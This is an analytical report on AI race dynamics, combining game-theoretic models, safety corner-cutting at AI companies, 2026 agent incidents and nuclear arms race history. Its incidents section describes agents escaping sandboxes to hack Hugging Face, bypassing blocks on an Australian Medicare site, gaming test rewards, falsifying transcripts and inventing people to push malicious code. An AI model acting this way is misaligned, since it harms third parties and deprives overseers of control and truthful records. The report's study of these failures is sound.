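Countries make this choice repeatedly, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat. In each round, with probability p, AGI does not arrive and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets C if both held back and D if both raced. If only one raced, it gets F and the other gets E. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives, the payoffs in the table apply and the game ends.

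If each country has to pick one policy and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

Suppose c is 10 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. The left side is then about 0.67, so holding back must earn at least that much more per round than racing alone does. This seems unlikely in an industry that makes its money by selling the newest models.

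Restraint is easier to sustain if countries can respond to each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both hold back until one of them races, and then both race for good. After some rearranging, the condition for restraint is

c + (p / (1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

If all the interim returns are zero, this condition becomes c > (1 − p) × 16. When c is 10, the two countries would race in a one-off game, but in the repeated game they can hold back as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below 62.5%. A country that cheats benefits from its head start for only one round, and it starts a race in which it will lose c whenever AGI arrives.

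A round in this game is roughly the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. If that takes a month, a country gains little by cheating because AGI is unlikely to arrive before the response, but if it takes five years, the cheat may already have won. Abraham and colleagues therefore put great weight on ways for each side to check what the other is doing. Restraint also becomes harder to keep as AGI looks closer, because there is less time left to punish a cheat. If both sides knew which round would be the last, the threat of punishment would fail altogether. Each would race in the last round, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the one before, and so on back to the start.

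### Once the race is under way

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at a later moment, when the technology is ready and each country must decide whether to deploy it before the other does. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Deploying it costs 20, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which each country loses 500. A country that deploys first can expect −40, which is 80 from the prize, minus 100 for the risk of disaster and 20 for deployment. If it lets its rival go first, it can expect −100, because it faces the same risk with no share in the prize. So it deploys, even though it expects a loss.

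If the disaster causes a loss of 1,000 instead, the figures become −140 and −200, so deploying first is still better by 60. The size of the disaster doesn't change this gap because it lowers both figures by the same amount. Tan's "suicide region", the range of cases in which rivals deploy even though they expect a loss, grows with the size of the disaster. In this example, it covers any prize worth between 25 and 150 when the loss from the disaster is 500, and between 25 and 275 when the loss is 1,000.

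This result differs from the finding that a worse disaster makes restraint easier because, in Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway and at the same risk, so waiting prevents nothing. Abraham and colleagues' game gives the same result in that situation, since the payoff from racing against a rival that races is 16 whatever the value of c. Tan makes this point too, and treats the AGI race as already begun. That is a large assumption, because one of the two governments has shown little public sign of a crash programme. But a government that wrongly made the same assumption would still behave as the model predicts.

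Tan also concludes that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. Sharing the prize would help more. In the example with a disaster that causes a loss of 500, the suicide region disappears if the loser is guaranteed about 45% of the prize.

### How far to trust the models

Nobody has measured A, B, c or x, so the models can show the direction of a change's effect but not how likely a race is. They all assume that caution slows a country down. Abraham and colleagues point out that haste might instead cause small accidents, followed by a public backlash that slows the country that hurried. Some of the models' other assumptions make a race look worse than it may be, and others make it look better.

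Most of the models end when one side wins, but a loser can carry on and build its own AGI. If it can catch up quickly, B is larger and there is less reason to race. But then both states can cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take less care when the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. At full enmity, if the two states contribute equally to overall safety and neither knows its capability, each chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's safety level mattered.

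A mutual pause can also be harder to keep when one state is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard that each choose to pause or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced. The paper argues that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. By the paper's formulas, two equal states could keep to a mutual pause if the winner takes everything, luck plays only a small part, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning is good. Under the same assumptions, if one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it would pause but the laggard would race. The laggard would agree to pause only if a catastrophe were about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good.

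The laggard's behaviour also depends on how far behind it is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that has little capability, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile laggard that is closer to the leader will take the risk while still behind. They also find that making a technology safer can backfire, because states may respond by using riskier versions of it. China is months behind in models but far behind in computing power, so it could be either kind of laggard.

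Roussel and colleagues also differ from Abraham and colleagues on whether one country's caution helps. In the RAND game, a single racing country exposes both to the full harm. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a careful country that wins prevents the catastrophe. If the harm is large enough, about nine times the value of winning for two equal states in the same conditions, each should pause even while the other races. There is not yet enough evidence to tell which model is closer to the truth. A country's caution does more good if AGI arrives once and its first owner can control what follows than if any laboratory in a hurry could cause a disaster.

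The two sides may also disagree about c. Suppose, with the RAND figures, that the United States puts c at 30 and China puts it at 10. China will race because its gain of 16 exceeds 10. The United States would prefer joint restraint, but if it expects China to race, it will race too. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing evidence that includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

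Fear of a disaster can even speed up a race if each side trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose each country in Tan's example instead believes that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%. Each then expects that going first would cut the risk of a disaster by 20 percentage points. If a disaster means a loss of 500, going first reduces the expected loss by 100, so each country would deploy even if AGI brought it no other benefit. A larger disaster makes the case for going first stronger. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who may all be sincere even though their companies cannot each be safer than the others.

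Another assumption of the two-country models is that governments decide how fast their companies go. In the United States, firms make most of those decisions, and they race one another. A firm keeps much of the profit from AGI but bears only a small part of the harm from a disaster, so its c is lower than its country's. Firms may therefore race even when both governments would rather hold back. Governments are not single players either. Roussel and colleagues observe that an American president's party also has to think about the next election, which favours quick results.

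Finally, a state that is losing the race can attack its rival as well as speed up, a choice that political scientists usually study through models of bargaining before war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds this option to a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is the opposite of what Abraham and colleagues hoped. More rounds give a country time to punish cheating, but they may also give it more chances to do damage. The two countries gain a reason to cooperate only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread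 of AGI to others. In that case, they have a reason to work together to keep AGI from spreading.

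## Has competition made AI accidents more likely so far?

Competition has led AI companies to cut some corners on safety, much as the models of a race predict. In 2026 AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. None of the published investigations concluded that competition caused the break-ins, and one of the accidents happened at an organisation that has no competitors.

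### Corner-cutting

Before a company releases a model, outside testers usually look for dangerous abilities. According to Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, companies in 2023 sometimes held back a finished model for many months. By 2025, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a model.

The testers may have become more efficient. Brundage accepts this as part of the explanation, but argues that better testing should have led companies to fix more faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and coding tools from Anthropic and others cheated on problems they were supposed to solve. These faults were more embarrassing than dangerous, but a company that misses them in a short test could also miss more dangerous ones.

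Brundage also points to weak protection of model weights. RAND researchers found in 2024 that the leading companies were years away from being able to keep out the most capable state hackers, although some expected to build extremely powerful systems before then. Good security slows researchers down and brings no benefit until somebody attacks, so a company in a hurry has a reason to put it off.

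The most direct evidence is in the companies' own safety policies. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said it might relax its safeguards if competitors did. OpenAI attached conditions, including publicly admitting the change. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. Its new policy separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead.

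These companies are behaving like the players in the models, whose caution depends on what their rivals do. Their policies allow them to lower their standards, which shows that they are willing to do so but doesn't prove that lower standards caused any particular accident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It gave tens of thousands of agents hacking puzzles in computer environments meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got round both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products, because it wanted to see everything the models could do.

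Some of the puzzles may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the puzzles the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI invited in three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

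The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers without solving the puzzles. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked, because they wrongly expected it to check how they had obtained each answer. The attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical in their logged reasoning.

The damage was limited. According to OpenAI's longer technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and some internal data. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

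OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of one of its internal systems. It took that system offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers four days later. OpenAI learned of its part in the attack only on 20 July, after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

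### Incidents in Britain and Australia

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had a similar accident in the same month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

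In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters against misuse, so they had not escaped.

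Another incident, which TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates to 18 June, came to light in September. An OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicines when it entered non-public parts of a website for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, Australian officials say the agent got past repeated blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that OpenAI's published account does not confirm that the agent wrote any files. OpenAI and the Australian officials both say there is no evidence that it reached patients' records.

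Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August but told Australia only in September, through a general email address. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and said that OpenAI "should have handled our response better", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

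The public record of AI accidents is probably incomplete. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said nothing about an earlier incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, until Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed employees to do so.

### Was haste to blame?

OpenAI does not name haste or competition among the causes of the Hugging Face attack. It blames its models' habit of cheating to earn rewards in training, their persistence with impossible tasks, its own failure to act on early warnings, and gaps in monitoring. OpenAI already used AI to watch agents' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

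Nobody independent has examined whether OpenAI rushed. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding a serious compromise, which looks hasty. Competition could explain this, since a company racing to release a model would want its test results quickly. But staff who had underestimated the danger might have made the same decision without a deadline, and OpenAI says the leaders handling the response did not yet understand how the agents were communicating.

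AISI sells nothing and has no rival to beat, but its accident involved a similar mistake, so this kind of failure can happen without commercial pressure on the tester. However, AISI partly blames the speed of progress. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

Competition can therefore cause accidents even at organisations that are trying to be careful. If it brings stronger models sooner, precautions that were good enough in the spring may be out of date by the summer. Nobody knows how much sooner models arrive because of competition.

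METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones. This could mean that every company is rushing, or that no company yet knows how to train capable agents that do not cheat, however much time it takes. The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) lean towards the second explanation, since they doubt that better security alone would prevent a repeat.

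### From a break-in to mass casualties

None of these incidents came close to a WMD-scale accident, meaning one as deadly as a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. But the AI abilities that might cause one are growing, most visibly in cyberattacks.

In December 2026 AISI reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in both July incidents, never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start.

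Criminals and spies are also using AI agents to attack computer networks. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes research by the security firm Dream on an intrusion that compromised 85 government accounts and then spread to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. To kill thousands of people, an attacker inside an energy company's network would still have to keep power or water off for a long time or cause a physical disaster at a plant, and engineers can often run equipment by hand or restore it within days.

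Biological weapons are a more obvious source of mass deaths, but it is less clear how much AI helps with them. Anthropic has one risk threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published in September, it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

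The best experiment is more reassuring, although it tested older models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is evidence against Brundage's prediction that AI would make biological attacks dramatically easier by the end of 2025. It does not show what the models of late 2026 can do, or how much they would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills that novices lack.

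Stolen weights would make both dangers worse, because a thief can remove a model's safeguards. In July, after breaking into Hugging Face, the agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which suggests that protection is still poor. A hostile state would have more patience and more people than the agents had. OpenAI has since tightened access to its weights. But the best open-weight models are only some months behind the leaders, so most of what a thief could steal today will soon be free to download. Better security therefore gives defenders only a little more time to prepare.

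In a loss of control, the agents themselves would do the harm. The agents in July were pursuing a better test score, and their attack wound down as their test runs ended. For a similar event to kill many people, agents would need a reason to keep going, access to something lethal, and operators who did not notice or could not stop them. OpenAI did not notice the July attack for a week. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. This is worrying because operators depend on such records to see what agents have done. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

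### Small groups with terrible weapons

James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. In Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the state would have to disable the rival's nuclear forces with a method it could never fully test, and that the rival would have many ways to respond. He considers wider access to weapons of mass destruction a more serious threat, because individuals and small groups would face no such obstacle if AGI could guide them through making a biological, chemical or radiological weapon. He also fears that they could use AI for campaigns of mass subversion, which would break down trust within a society.

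The comparison is persuasive because a small group needs to succeed only once, and the threat of retaliation does little to deter people who have no territory to lose or do not expect to survive. But a group still has to obtain materials and do difficult practical work, as the laboratory trial shows. Governments have far greater resources, and AI may also help them detect an outbreak and design a vaccine. Harm from small groups could therefore be more likely than conquest but smaller in scale.

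If Fearon is right, how carefully every developer behaves matters more than who wins the race. A model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers both Americans and Chinese, whichever country it comes from. Brundage expects that models "good enough" for such an attack will become widely available before effective safeguards do. If so, a less advanced developer that rushes could do as much harm as the leader.

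### Companies or countries?

Almost all the evidence of corner-cutting is about companies. Brundage attributes the corner-cutting he has seen so far to fierce competition between firms, and expects the consequences to become more serious as governments adopt AI for national security. The three companies whose policies let them relax their precautions when a rival is careless are among one another's closest competitors. No published investigation connects the Hugging Face, British or Australian incidents to fear of China.

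All of those incidents involved American models. That does not show that Chinese companies are safer, because they may have had accidents without disclosing them.

Rivalry between states has a less direct effect by weakening the restraints on companies. Rendall and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom in regulation as well as in safety practices. President Trump, for example, is willing to accept guardrails only if they do not leave America far behind China. Companies can also cite the rivalry when they ask for freedom to move faster. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Mark Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

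A government with no foreign rival might have ordered an independent inquiry into the attack, or set legal standards for such tests. It might also have done nothing, since governments are often slow to regulate new industries. The evidence so far suggests that the direct pressure on safety comes from competition between companies, and that competition between countries gives governments a reason not to reduce that pressure.

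### Signs of restraint

Some companies have made their models less capable for the sake of safety. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese open-weight model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a far more capable hacking tool to the public. Removing training data is harder to undo than adding filters, because people who download a model can switch off its filters but have to retrain it to supply knowledge that it never learned. Moonshot's model still led its open-weight rivals, which suggests that this much restraint does little to weaken a company's competitive position.

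OpenAI gave up more, at least for a time. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company said the work had caused significant cost and delay. Abraham and colleagues had suggested that haste might lead to accidents that slow a developer down, and this pause is a small example. But the delay was short. OpenAI's August account describes the Astra model as "upcoming", and the public was using it by October.

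Companies have also let in more outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

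These arrangements should allow a closer look than the investigators got in their six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. But evaluators who depend on a company's permission have a reason to be tactful. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge they were conscious that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions when drafting and editing it.

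## What did the nuclear arms race show, and how far does the comparison hold?

The nuclear arms race is the closest precedent for a race to AGI. The United States twice rushed to build weapons because it overestimated a rival. Accidents and false alarms were common, though none caused a nuclear explosion or a war. Similar errors could easily happen with AI, and some of the conditions that kept the peace may be missing.

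### Racing against an imagined rival

After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, refugee physicists feared that Germany would build a bomb. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt in August 1939, and the same fear later drove the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. But by early 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. German scientists continued small-scale reactor research, but Germany had in effect dropped out of the race before the Americans did most of their building.

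In November 1944, an American intelligence team captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg, which showed that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat soon left the Manhattan Project because he thought it no longer had a purpose. Almost everyone else stayed, since the United States was still fighting Japan and had nearly finished a weapon that cost about $2 billion. It dropped two atomic bombs on Japanese cities in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

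In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. This supposed "missile gap" also had effects that lasted after the error was corrected. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American intelligence to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet missiles, but Kennedy's government and its successor still built about 1,000. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known Soviet plans better. The Soviet Union built more missiles in turn, and by the early 1970s it had more long-range missiles than the United States.

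Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival's progress. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA still thought that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953.

Governments could also overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress in AI. American officials who assume, on little public evidence, that China's government has a crash programme for AGI may be repeating the mistake of 1942, when Americans feared that Germany was ahead in building a bomb. Outsiders can test the models that companies release, but they could still miss a secret programme, as the Americans did with the Soviet one.

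### Accidents and false alarms

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. On one of them, most of the arming steps took place as they would have over a target. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that none had detected a missile, and called off the alert within minutes.

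On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the warning.

Less serious alarms were routine. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 1,152 moderately serious alarms in the American system between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week.

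The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that such events are normal in organisations of this kind. He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had identified two features that make accidents inevitable in the long run, even if they are rare. These are complexity, where parts of a system affect each other in ways its designers did not foresee, and tight coupling, where a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Sagan added that safety measures can themselves cause accidents, and that organisations learn slowly because people hide their mistakes.

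One of Sagan's cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962 a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at airfields across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Kempkey and colleagues cite another of Sagan's cases, from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where the air force rushed its new Minuteman missiles into service. Only one control centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks, so a single crew could have launched them without authority.

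Sagan's critics reply that deterrence held. People caught every false alarm, partly because officers knew a real attack would be suicidal for the attacker and so doubted what their screens showed. The superpowers also backed opposite sides in dozens of wars without fighting each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues think the risk was still high, and that leaders contained it because they had hours to decide, reliable ways to talk to each other, and some distance from the forces they supported.

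The absence of a nuclear war since the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949 is good evidence against a very high yearly risk, but not against a risk that makes war more likely than not within a lifetime. If the chance of nuclear war had been 4% a year, the world would have had a 4% chance of getting through the following 77 years without one. At 1% a year, it would have had a 46% chance.

Sagan's argument applies well to AI agents. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents influenced one another in ways nobody had planned, and staff who received an early alert let the test continue. The reply that deterrence held is weaker for AI agents, because fear of retaliation makes a government slower to launch missiles but does not stop an agent from breaking into a network.

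### Do arms races lead to war?

An arms race could also lead to war without an accident, by making each side more afraid of the other. Political scientists test this by comparing disputes in which both sides had been building up their forces with disputes in which they had not. A dispute here means a confrontation in which a state threatens or uses force.

In 1979 Michael Wallace reported that disputes between countries in an arms race were far more likely to escalate to war than other disputes. Critics, including Paul Diehl, objected that Wallace had not published his measure of arms races, that it could mistake one country arming alone for a race, and that most of his wars were parts of the two world wars, split into pairs of countries. Diehl's own count in 1983 showed a much smaller gap. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried different measures of arms races and different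 sets of disputes, and found a significant link between arms races and escalation with every combination. Miller (2025), a political scientist, reviews this debate for students and adds a test using newer data on rival states.

| | Disputes studied | Ended in war after an arms race | Ended in war without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
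| Sample, 1997 | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller, 2025 | 2,324 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Diehl's gap could easily be due to chance, since one war fewer would have cut his 23% to 15%. Sample's result is much less likely to be due to chance. If arms races made no difference, about 6 of the 53 disputes that followed one should have become wars, but 14 did. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. Sample also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years.

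All these comparisons begin with a dispute, so they leave out any arms race that deterred disputes altogether. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) avoided this by first identifying arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 and then looking for disputes. Rivals that raced had more disputes and more wars than those that did not.

This does not show that the races caused the wars. States arm against the enemies they expect to fight, and the hostility that starts a race may also start a war. Suppose that 30% of disputes between bitter enemies become wars, compared with 5% of disputes between other countries, whether or not the countries have been racing. If 80 of every 100 disputes after an arms race are between bitter enemies, 25 of the 100 will end in war. If only 20 of every 100 disputes without a preceding race are between bitter enemies,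 10 will end in war. These figures would be similar to the real ones even though racing had no effect.

Comparing only rivals with rivals, as Gibler and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because some rivals are more hostile than others and the same pair can become more hostile over time. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. In *Anticipating War?*, Sample (2016) addressed the objection that states arm because they already expect a war. Sample found from historical cases that states do come to expect war, but only after their relations have worsened, partly through policies such as arming. This makes it more plausible that arms races themselves help cause war. The cases were wars over territory, as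 a war over Taiwan would be.

The newest evidence suggests that military strength may slightly reduce conflict. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, studied 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher spending did not raise the risk of conflict in the short run. A 12% increase was associated with a 2% fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. In democracies the fall was 3.6%, while in autocracies the risk rose by 0.84%. However, most of the conflicts were civil wars, and a country can raise its spending without being in a race. For pairs of countries, higher joint spending was associated with fewer conflicts only when the count included indirect ones, such as supporting the other country's enemies. Higher spending was also associated with more deaths in the wars that occurred.

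*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample, 2002) may offer the most relevant result for a race between the United States and China. It found that military build-ups made disputes between major powers more likely to become wars before 1945, but not after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, and *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes deterrence as central to how the superpowers avoided total war. If that is right, the pre-1945 pattern exaggerates the danger as long as AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. Two researchers interviewed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours said the stakes of the whole competition depend on whether it does.

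The AI competition also may not be the kind of race that these studies measured. Kempkey and colleagues report Paul Scharre's argument that it is not, because military spending on AI has grown far more slowly than spending in real arms races and AI is a general technology with no units to count. But they also cite research showing that arms races are most dangerous between existing rivals, and the United States and China are already rivals.

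### Why limits took so long

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once international controls were working. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June. An international authority would control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors, and would have the right to inspect any country. No state could veto punishment for violations. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and agree on controls afterwards.

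Each order of steps required one side to take the larger risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own work while the Americans still had their bombs. The Soviet proposal would have required the Americans to disarm with no way to check that others were not building bombs in secret. Neither government behaved as though it expected a deal. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

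The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very little until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect such tests from a distance. The ban left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

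The United States and the Soviet Union did not limit their missile numbers until 1972, ten years after the Cuban missile crisis, so the fear it caused was not enough by itself to produce limits. By then each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos without permission. A country that is behind suspects that any freeze is meant to keep it behind, and the historian Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States.

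The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries fitted more warheads. The world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. It is now about 12,300, according to Ferguson. An AI agreement that limited only the number of chips could have a similar result, because developers would work harder to get better models from the chips they were allowed.

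### How AI differs from the bomb

Both races depend on a scarce physical ingredient, enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI. In both, secrecy makes it hard to judge how far a rival has got, and scientists who helped create the technology have warned of its dangers. But the two races differ in at least four large ways.

An AI model is easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. The Soviet Union had the American bomb design from its spies by 1945, but still needed four years to produce plutonium and test a bomb. Someone with enough chips could run a model the same day they stole its weights. Warheads can be counted, but nobody can be sure how many copies of a model exist, or that a state which promised to delete one has done so. Cold War arms control methods therefore suit chips and data centres much better than models.

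Governments ran the nuclear race, but private firms are running most of the AGI race. Nuclear contractors built parts for bombs and lobbied for contracts, but they could not sell a warhead to the public or decide when to test one. AI companies choose what to train and when to release it. If two governments agreed to slow down, they would have to impose the agreement on firms that had not negotiated it. They could do so by law, but that would take longer than ordering a state laboratory to stop.

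A warhead also has only one use. Nuclear technology has peaceful uses too, but Ferguson points out that the world has only 436 working reactors, far fewer than it has warheads. AI's civilian uses spread first, and more than a billion people already rely on them. A country would lose medical research and office software by giving up advanced AI, but not by giving up its bombs. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that leaders feel less urgency about controlling information technologies because the harms are intangible and the uses are many. Everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do at Hiroshima before Baruch made his offer, and AI has caused nothing comparable.

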